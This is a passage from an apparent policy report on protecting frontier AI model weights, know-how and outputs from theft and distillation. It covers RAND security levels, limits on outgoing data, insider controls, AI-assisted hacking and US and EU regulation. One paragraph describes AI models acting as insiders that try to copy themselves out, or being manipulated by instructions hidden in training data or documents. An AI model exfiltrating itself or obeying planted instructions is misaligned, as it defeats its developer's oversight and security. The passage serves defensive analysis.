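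RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for routine use in 2024. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among the priorities they considered. It still has gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor in the same machine for part of their protection, and manufacturers do not design commercial versions to withstand a physical attack. Customers who want stronger protection have to persuade chipmakers early, because engineers must build these features into a chip before its design is final.

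### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who gets past the other defences still has to move a very large file. If the thief needs *S* bytes and the network lets data out at a rate of *r* bytes an hour, a theft over the network takes at least

*T* = *S*/*r* hours.

A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection. Copying it from a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples, would take about 285 years.

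Compression can shorten that time, so RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. The table applies that assumption to two of RAND's examples, the server limit and a monthly allowance of one gigabyte for each approved researcher.

| Permitted outgoing data | Whole file (1 TB) | One-tenth of the file (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour in total | 285 years | 29 years |
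| 1 GB a month, one account | 83 years | 8 years |
| 1 GB a month each, 50 accounts | 20 months | 2 months |

A developer should limit its researchers' total output as well as each person's share, because small allowances add up. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the weights' size each year, but 50 researchers who used their full allowances would send out 60 per cent. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts might have what they needed in two months, less than the four months or so that open models have lately taken on average to catch up with the best closed ones. The developer should set the total limit so that a theft would take longer than the model is likely to stay worth stealing.

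A limit built into the network hardware still works if the intruder has taken over the software or if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues require one around each "weight enclave", their term for an isolated group of machines that can read the weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and staff must use encrypted disks to move anything too large for the limit.

Limiting outgoing data could be very inconvenient. Developers that spread a training run over several data centres need to move large amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make such training infeasible. A popular public service also sends out a great deal of text. At roughly four bytes a token, 250 billion tokens a day come to about a terabyte, so a limit high enough to serve customers would also allow the weights to be sent out. The draft says that developers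 will need other controls if a model's normal output is not much smaller than its weights. For internal use, developers can reduce the output by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only the answers.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Their usefulness probably depends on the model, because limits suit a large model with few users much better than a small model with millions of users.

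### Staff, suppliers and buildings

An employee could carry the weights out on a disk, which network limits would not prevent. The insider-threat programme that RAND sets out for SL3 includes background checks for everyone, further screening every six months for people with access to the weights, and an easy way for staff to report suspicious behaviour. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases in which employees were convicted of taking information.

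Such signs are less useful for finding a thief than that figure suggests. Suppose one person in a company of 1,000 is a thief, with a 40 per cent chance of showing a warning sign, and 5 per cent of honest staff show the same sign. Managers would flag about 50 honest people, and a flagged person would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the thief. A report of odd behaviour justifies checking access logs, but not accusing anyone. Careless accusations could drive away researchers, as some of the China Initiative's cases may have done.

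Requiring two people to approve any sensitive action stops a lone thief whatever their motives, so security depends less on judging character. Under the draft SL5 standard, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

Companies cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, but limited to information that a private employer can lawfully obtain. They leave open whether this is good enough against a foreign intelligence service. They would rescreen people with the highest clearance only every 13 months, which is less often than RAND recommends at SL3, but would monitor them intensively in between.

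Intruders can also get in through equipment. A chip altered during manufacture could bypass every other protection, so Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery and to inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. Data travelling between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Developers have much less choice of AI chips, because few companies make advanced ones. RAND also recommends that developers check the supplier of their air conditioning, since hackers have broken in through remote access to building equipment.

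Physical protection becomes much stricter as the levels rise. SL3 requires locked or guarded data centres, frequent patrols and regular searches for unauthorised devices. The SL5 draft includes requirements modelled on the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. It bans wireless devices, allows windows only where safety codes demand them, and requires shielding because eavesdroppers can sometimes recover data from the radio signals that computers emit.

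Outside testers can check whether all this works in practice. At SL3, a developer pays an elite team of hackers, called a red team, to attack its systems, and gives them its code and an employee's login so that they can imitate an insider. At SL4, testers regularly try to get the weights out. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for such tests second for cost-effectiveness, though some of the study's contributors work for a company that sells this kind of testing. The tests are better at showing a developer what to repair than at showing that its weights are safe, because a foreign state may have more time, more money and methods that the testers have never seen.

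### Time and cost

RAND thought in 2024 that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritized them, but that some of the measures against the most capable states might take around five years. Its report and the draft standard suggest the following division.

| | Within about a year | Several years |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Fewer copies, fewer people, safer software for using the weights | Isolated networks for training and research |
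| Chips | Confidential computing where current chips allow it | Chips that protect weights without relying on the rest of the machine |
| Staff | Background checks, monitoring, approval by two people | Vetting close to government standards, perhaps with new legal powers |
| Buildings | Locks, guards and regular searches | Shielded facilities |

Developers that need SL5 soon have to order chips and plan buildings for it while they are still finishing SL3. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A company could then postpone the most disruptive restrictions until it had a model that justified them, but it would have to pay for the buildings and equipment well before that.

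There appears to be no published estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. Without an estimate, nobody can check whether the cost of SL5 falls below the Gordon-Loeb ceiling for a particular model.

Slower research may be a bigger loss to a developer than the money spent on the buildings. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Suppose strict security slows a developer's research by 10 per cent. After a year it is 1.2 months behind where it would have been, which is 30 per cent of a four-month lead over its rivals. If a theft would wipe out that lead, then on that basis alone the developer would accept the slowdown only if the security reduced the annual chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points. If losses to others are also counted, a much smaller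 reduction could justify the slowdown.

### What developers have reached

Developers publish more about their planned security than about what they have in place. Anthropic made one of the more specific claims about existing security in May 2025, when it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 security standard. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

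Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. SL3 is meant to stop attackers including insiders, while ASL-3 leaves the most sophisticated insiders out of scope. Google's safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends specific levels for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell from these recommendations what level Google has reached.

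Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety policies of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on 65 criteria, of which protection against theft was only one part. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

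Low scores are not surprising in such a young industry. The scores also measure what companies put in writing, so a developer with excellent security but a vague policy would do badly. But Stelling and colleagues found that the wording often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept its promises. Many policies say the company "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate". Some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

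No outside body appears to have published a test showing that a frontier developer meets SL3 or higher. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests their companies take the problem seriously, but contributors do not necessarily endorse it, according to the draft. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Until such audits exist, a government has to rely largely on developers' own accounts of their security.

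Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed public description of a company's defences would help attackers. Independent auditors could examine the defences privately and publish only the security level reached and the date of the test.

### Whether a company can withstand a state

Many security specialists doubt that any private company can keep out a determined state. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that AI companies lack the legal powers, intelligence and resources to do so alone. It cites Chinese intrusions at Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies, and a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed design details.

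RAND's evidence supports much of this. Hackers have broken into US intelligence agencies, which take security more seriously than most companies do. A state can also reuse tools and access it has built up over years, so one more operation may cost it far less than the total budgets in RAND's table suggest. RAND expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

A defence can be worth having even if the strongest attacker could defeat it. A state that expects no punishment will attempt a theft when the weights are worth more to it than *C*/*s*, where *C* is the cost of the operation and *s* is its chance of success. If a $10 million operation has a 50 per cent chance of success, it makes sense for any model worth more than $20 million to the state. If better defences raise the cost to $1 billion for the same chance, the model has to be worth more than $2 billion.

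The supply of skilled people limits states as well. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5 to stop. To steal weights from a developer at SL4, a state would therefore have to use one of those few operations and forgo another important target. Defences that eventually fail may still delay the thief until the model is out of date, or give the developer time to notice the attack. They also keep out criminals and rival companies, which lack a state's resources.

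This argument is weakest for the most important models. A state that expected a stolen model to speed up its own AI research by years might well pay $1 billion. Thieves can also choose among developers. If two companies have equally good models, one at SL4 and the other at SL2, a state will probably target the second, and the first company's spending will have protected its own business but not the country's lead. Google's safety framework makes a similar point, that one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not take them. A government therefore has reason to care most about the least protected developer near the frontier.

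### AI-assisted hacking

RAND based its 2024 levels on what human attackers could do. AI models have become much better at hacking since then. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in two years, and developers may have to wait longer than that for some of the protections they need.

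Early demonstrations of AI hacking used imitation networks. The Cipher Brief describes one in which a model took 246 actions to infiltrate a copy of the network of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

Stronger AI models may let attackers do things that RAND expected only from more capable attackers. Eight of the 38 attack methods RAND listed were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but not for states. If a gang can use an AI model to find large numbers of unknown software flaws, a developer at SL3 may no longer be safe from gangs. The best open models are already useful for finding such flaws, and their owners cannot switch them off.

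AI also makes repeated attempts cheaper. An attack with a 5 per cent chance of success will probably fail if tried once, but 50 independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because a developer that noticed the early ones would respond.

Defenders will also have less time to fix security flaws. Under RAND's SL3, a company has two days to install critical security updates on staff devices and seven days on its main systems. Those deadlines are based on the assumption that attackers need some time to work out how to exploit a newly announced flaw. If a model can do this in hours, a company that meets the seven-day deadline may still leave its main systems exposed for most of a week.

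Frontier developers have some advantages over attackers. They can use their newest models before anyone outside the company, and they can search their own code for flaws with full knowledge of how it works. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked research on using AI to write more secure code fifth in importance. But an attacker needs only enough flaws to reach the weights, so a developer has to find and repair every serious one. Repairs also take time, even when an AI model finds the flaw immediately.

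AI models inside the company are another risk because they may have access that outsiders lack. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model as a kind of insider if it tries to copy itself out or if an attacker has manipulated it. An attacker might manipulate a model by hiding instructions in its training data or in a document it reads. The draft standard requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automated screening, but notes that nobody can yet screen reliably against a sophisticated attacker. It also bars experiments written by AI models from the weight enclaves, where only tested and approved code may run.

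Better hacking tools strengthen the case for defences that do not depend on flawless software. An intruder who uses an AI model to find a new flaw in an operating system may get onto the server, but still cannot make a hardware-limited connection carry more data.

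## Protecting know-how and model outputs

A limit on outgoing data can keep a file of several terabytes inside a building, but it cannot stop an engineer from describing a new training method to an outsider. Model outputs are hard to protect because a developer selling access to a model has to send its outputs to strangers. Protecting know-how mostly restricts the developer's own staff, and protecting outputs mostly restricts its customers, though nearly all of these people are honest.

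### How know-how leaks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to obtain an AI company's know-how. Of these, 38 also appear in RAND's earlier list for model weights. The other six are:

- learning secrets from former employees;
- drawing them out of current staff in conversation;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
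- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

Most of these theft methods work because a valuable idea can be small enough to explain in a few sentences. For example, someone could have given away the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a phone call or at a party. Other know-how is much bulkier, such as a training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code, but a company cannot assume that its most valuable know-how will be bulky. The same technique also tends to exist in code, in documents and messages, and in the memory of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these.

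The experts worried most about secrets leaking through people. Staff can accidentally give secrets away in conversations and conference talks, and intelligence officers exploit this by starting technical discussions that seem innocent. AI researchers make good targets because openness is the norm in their field and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some leaks, such as those from exposed passwords, badly configured systems or careless former employees. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code creates another risk, because it may suggest a secret method to an employee who is not supposed to know it.

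### Compartments and monitoring

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up levels for know-how that match the levels for weights, but a company can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

| Know-how level | Main additions | How feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures | Little burden; many developers may already do this |
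| 3 | Formal compartments, background checks, monitoring software, no personal devices for research | Noticeable constraints, but similar to those at defence contractors |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, review of publications, limits on foreign travel, searches on leaving secure areas | Changes how the whole organisation works; may need government help |
| 5 | No remote work, staff confined to one compartment, government-style clearances, possibly living on site | Takes years to prepare and probably needs government help |

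Compartments are the main defence at every level above the first. A compartment is a body of information that only named people may see, so a disloyal or careless employee can reveal only part of what the company knows.

Suppose a developer has ten secret methods and one of its researchers is passing secrets to a rival. If every researcher knows all ten methods, the rival gets all ten. If the developer divides its researchers into five groups that each know two different methods, the rival gets only two. But ten methods form 45 pairs, and for 40 of those pairs, no researcher would know both methods. This could hinder research if new ideas often come from combining two methods. With two groups that each know five different methods, a leak would expose five methods, but there would be 20 pairs in which some researchers know both.

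A company can give a few senior people access to every compartment so that someone can still connect ideas across them, but those people then become the best targets for bribery or hiring. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments would work in only one, or a few closely related ones.

Monitoring software learns how each employee normally behaves and flags unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in downloads. At level 4, the operating system also marks copies of sensitive files and stops them from going to unapproved places. Such a system might have caught Linwei Ding, who evaded Google's monitoring by copying text into another program. Companies can also give different groups slightly different versions of a document, so that a leaked copy shows which group it came from. This would give prosecutors good evidence, but some staff would be working from documents with deliberate errors.

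Staff also lose privacy. Level 4 includes analysing their messages, building-entry records and travel, and requires those with the most sensitive access to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a proposal to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and limit insider threats.

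### Foreign staff

US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the sharing happens within the United States. Permanent residents and published technology are exempt. The rules cover much of the know-how for making advanced chips but have generally not covered methods of training AI models.

A developer that screens workers by citizenship more strictly than the export rules require may break anti-discrimination law. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US government claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against immigrants who were allowed to work. The law makes an exception when another law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. This is one reason a private company would probably need government help to reach level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company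 at that level could limit its most sensitive know-how to people with clearances from a single country.

A nationality rule could do serious harm to American AI, which depends on researchers from abroad. It would exclude many honest people and still admit citizens who steal. Supporters can reply that a foreign government has more power over someone whose family lives under its control. Compartmentalizing information and requiring two-person approval reduce the damage such a person could do, without excluding anyone for their nationality.

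### The cost of secrecy

Security measures slow research by limiting whom researchers can talk to and where they can work. A 5 per cent slowdown sets a developer back 0.6 months a year. If the average theft of a method shortened the developer's lead by two months, the measures would have to prevent about three thefts every ten years to make up for the delay. Protecting methods that rivals are about to discover anyway might not be worth the delay.

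No study appears to have measured how much compartments slow research at AI companies. One comparison comes from the Second World War, when the US government imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019) found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. The orders kept inventions from almost everyone outside the war effort, whereas an AI company can still use its own secrets, so compartments probably slow a single company's research less.

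Limits on publication also make recruitment harder. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared job offers that the same biologists had received from different employers. Employers that let scientists publish tended to offer lower pay, which suggests that scientists will accept less money in order to publish. An AI company that bans publication may therefore have to pay more, or lose people who want an academic reputation. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. A delay like this hurts researchers less than a ban, and it may be long enough to protect a method that will soon be out of date.

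Secrecy can also hide problems from the public. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports. Exit agreements can protect trade secrets without stopping people from reporting dangers. US law already protects employees who disclose a secret in confidence to the government to report a suspected crime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2.

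The 20 experts disagreed sharply about security measures that would harm productivity and company culture. Both sides mostly accepted that security was needed and that strict measures would do harm, but they differed on whether the benefit would outweigh the harm in a particular company. Only one expert listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was better qualified to judge the threats than the effect on research.

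### Theft and changing jobs

When an employee leaves, a company should cancel their access, recover its devices and have the employee confirm that they have returned or deleted its data. It should also remind them of their duty to keep its secrets. These steps work well for files, but the employee will still remember what they learned.

Memorising a secret does not remove its legal protection. But engineers may lawfully take their general skill to a new job, and that includes a sense of which experiments are likely to fail. Under US federal law, a court cannot restrict someone's new job merely because of what they know. The former employer needs evidence that the person has misused a secret or threatens to do so. Copied files and messages to the new employer are much better evidence than the person's work history.

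In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets, including source code and methods for building data centres quickly. xAI had already sued Xuechen Li, an engineer it accused of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI, and Judge Rita Lin had temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

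In February 2026, Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file an amended complaint. xAI had described eight employees who left, some of whom had allegedly taken files. But it had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal or used anything they took. Hiring several people from a rival in a short time is not theft by the new employer, even if one of them took files.

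Some companies want to prevent such moves with non-compete terms, which bar former staff from working for a rival for a set period. California voids these terms in almost all cases, and since 2024 its law has covered agreements signed in other states. British courts may enforce reasonable non-competes. In April 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them during that time.

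Even a short wait can protect know-how that dates quickly. Suppose a company's secret methods each stay valuable for 12 months, and departing employees know an even mix of methods from new to 12 months old. On average, those methods have six months of value left when an employee leaves, and one and a half months left after a six-month wait.

Non-competes reduce movement between companies. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers than inventors in states that still did not enforce them. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do.

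It is not clear that governments should want non-competes to limit the movement of know-how. An engineer who moves from xAI to OpenAI takes know-how from one American company to another, so the country's lead over foreign rivals may not shrink. Moves abroad are a greater concern, but an American contract may not be enforceable against a foreign employer. A government worried about such moves would do better to make staying in the country attractive than to enforce non-competes at home.

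### Keeping distillers out

A company can protect its outputs by controlling who gets them, how many they get and how much the outputs reveal. Distillers usually need a large number of answers, and they especially want transcripts of the model's reasoning, which show how it breaks down a problem and corrects its mistakes.

Identity checks make it harder to open false accounts. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some business customers to show a government ID before using certain advanced models. Honest customers give up some privacy, and those without an accepted document may lose access.

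Distillers can avoid these checks by buying access from resellers or by using their own employees' accounts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, FBI and CISA advisory, the Chinese company StepFun spread its requests across a pool of such accounts.

Developers therefore look for signs that accounts are working together, such as similar payment details, requests sent at similar times or maximum usage as soon as the accounts open. Anthropic used request and infrastructure data to link one campaign to MiniMax, then checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that takes a week to investigate may lose the most valuable data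 before it bans any accounts.

Developers can also show customers less of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Distillers responded by asking models to write out their reasoning as part of the answer. Refusing every such request would also block legitimate users, such as a student who wants to see how to solve an equation.

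### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company controls how reasoning moves between accounts, uses classifiers (models that sort requests) to block attempts to extract that reasoning, and bans or limits accounts that keep trying. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

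Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, so failed attempts now cost distillers money. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic as a result of these measures.

If the figures are right, a distiller that used to need ten weeks to collect enough reasoning would now need about two years at best, and by then the model would be long out of date. But KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the results itself, on its own service, without an independent audit. The distillers may have moved to other providers.

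Exchanges that get past the defences may still be useful to a copier. Blocking 99 per cent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained about in February would leave 160,000, and the openly published project in Shanghai selected only about 5,000 answers. A small set of good examples can teach a model a particular skill, although copying a wide range of abilities probably takes many more.

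Defences like Anthropic's could also help to answer the question in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* If distillation is the main reason Chinese laboratories have kept up, and other American developers also block it, those laboratories should start to fall behind.

### What honest users lose

Anthropic says that its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. Because most requests are honest, even a rate that low can produce many wrong blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the system blocks 95 per cent of those attempts and 0.1 per cent of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 attempts and 999 honest requests, so more than half of the blocks would be mistakes.

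A company can avoid banning most honest users by waiting until an account has triggered several blocks. This doesn't protect researchers who study how models reason, because their daily work looks like extraction, and they may also have to pay for the blocked requests. KultureGeek reports that some customers had to adapt their software to Anthropic's new rules.

The US agencies recommended that developers give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, because a distiller that knows about the downgrade can switch accounts. Otherwise, it may train its own model on poor data. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without being told, and might publish misleading test results or make decisions based on them. The agencies said developers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes. That works only if the developer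 knows who they are, and independent evaluators may prefer to test a model anonymously.

Anthropic has already used hidden limits for a related purpose. In June 2026, it said its Fable 5 model would be less effective at some work on competing models, and that users would not be able to see the change. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. At the time, Anthropic's measures against distillation were visible to users.

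Academic researchers lose a source of training data as well. Interconnects notes that prominent early research on reasoning models used Google's Gemini. Developers could give approved researchers more access, but would then be choosing who gets to study their products.

### Shared alerts and federal guidance

No single company can see all of a distillation campaign that uses several providers. The agencies therefore want companies to share information about suspicious accounts. SecureWorld notes that their advisory does not specify who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would need.

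Competition law is one obstacle, because it is unclear how far it lets AI companies cooperate on security, according to Just Security. Sharing the technical signs of an attack is fairly easy to defend, but a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like a boycott. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would allow more sharing, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

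Shared alerts also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly concludes that a university laboratory is distilling its models and the others trust its alert, the laboratory could lose access to every leading model at once. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing evidence instead of conclusions, investigating for themselves and giving customers a way to appeal.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would add voluntary NIST standards on distillation attacks. Its Republican sponsor, Pat Harrigan, argues that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, then overtake them if the US market falters (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would have to define an attack in a way that still allows the sharing that helps open models improve.

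The bill gives NIST 180 days to begin working with industry. NIST would have to publish its standards within a year of establishing them, but MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no separate deadline for developing them. Any business that builds, sells or uses AI systems could take part, unless it is from a listed country. Johnson lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) adds Cuba.

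Even voluntary guidance could influence how developers treat customers, because a company accused of blocking someone unfairly could say it had followed federal standards. Academic researchers and ordinary customers therefore have a strong interest in how NIST defines an attack. The bill requires NIST to work out the definition with private companies, many of which would benefit from a broad one.

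## Making developers provide security, and paying for it

A developer that considers only its own losses will buy too little protection against the thefts that would hurt others most. A government that wants more security can require it, pay for it or make it a condition of something the developer wants.

| Tool | Who pays | Who checks | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Developer | Regulator | Vague wording, too few inspectors |
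| Published commitment | Developer | The public, sometimes a state prosecutor | The developer promises little, or rewrites the promise |
| Outside audit | Usually the developer | Private auditor | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Condition of a government contract | Government, through higher prices | The buying agency or an approved assessor | Misses developers and models outside the contract |
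| Condition of an export licence | Developer and its foreign customers | Export-control officials | Misses weights that stay in the country |
| Liability for harm | Developer or its insurer | Courts and insurers | Victims cannot trace the harm to the theft |
| Subsidy | Taxpayers | The agency that gives the money | Pays for security the developer would have bought anyway |
| Help from security agencies | Taxpayers | Mostly the agencies themselves | Secrecy, and state influence over the developer |

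A legal duty and a subsidy can produce the same security at very different costs to the developer. In the earlier example of expensive security, the best amount for society to spend on protecting a model was $809 million, which would cut the chance of theft from 10 to 3.7 per cent. That spending would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only about $126 million, so a law requiring the developer to pay for it all would leave it $683 million worse off.

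A subsidy will lead the developer to spend the right amount on security if the government's share of the cost equals other people's share of the loss. In the example, others bear $20 billion of a $22 billion loss, or about 91 per cent. If the government pays 91 per cent of every dollar spent, the developer pays 9 per cent of the cost and receives 9 per cent of the benefit, so the level of spending that is best for the developer is also best for society. The government pays about $735 million and the developer $74 million.

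The same subsidy is worse value when security is cheap. The developer would then spend $74 million without the subsidy, and the best amount is $250 million. The government would pay $227 million to get $176 million of extra security. It would also have to estimate the external loss before setting the rate, and check that the developer had not relabelled ordinary spending as security.

In theory, liability should make a developer treat other people's losses as its own. But the victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used the stolen model and that the developer's carelessness had allowed the theft. Even then, the damage might exceed everything the developer owns. Insurers could help by inspecting a developer's security before insuring the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments quickly settle whether insurers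 may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and that they require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover.

### The European Union

The strongest legal duty in force is Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, which requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or name a security level. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It covers companies that put their models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

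The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply. A draft from March 2025 asked for RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version leaves the level to the developer, which must set a "security goal" stating which attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to include outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders, so the minimum is close to SL3 without the name. For weights that the developer has not released, the measures include:

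- a register of every device and place that holds them;
- encryption in storage and in transit;
- limits on which people and software can reach them, with regular reviews;
- background checks on staff who have access;
- independent security reviews and red-team tests.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Signatories do not have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. For other models, the duty to protect the weights ends when the signatory publishes or securely deletes them.

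Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion, the maximum is nearly $2 billion. If such a company could save $100 million by neglecting security, a more than roughly 5 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine should deter it.

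That chance depends on whether anyone finds the neglect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act relies heavily on industry to regulate itself, and that effective oversight needs deep technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for. They are writing about AI agents, but inspecting a frontier developer's network also requires scarce expertise.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework, which must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify how strong this security must be.

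The company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A developer would clearly be in violation if it promised two-person approval for access to weights and then let engineers copy them alone. A violation would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only "appropriate" protection, so the law gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which takes in about $1 million every eight minutes.

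SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an intelligence service quietly copied a model, probably no one could trace an injury to the theft, so the developer might not have to report it. Signatories of the European Code must report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights out of the company, within five days of learning of it.

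New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, so it also relies on a published framework and does not specify a security level. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. How much they improve security will depend on what the auditors measure. An auditor who checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework can find full compliance even if the framework is weak.

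Congress may add a federal duty. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's authors is reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict, which would still let a state specify a security level. The bill is not law, and Democrats in the new Congress will have to negotiate with a Republican president.

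### Outside audits

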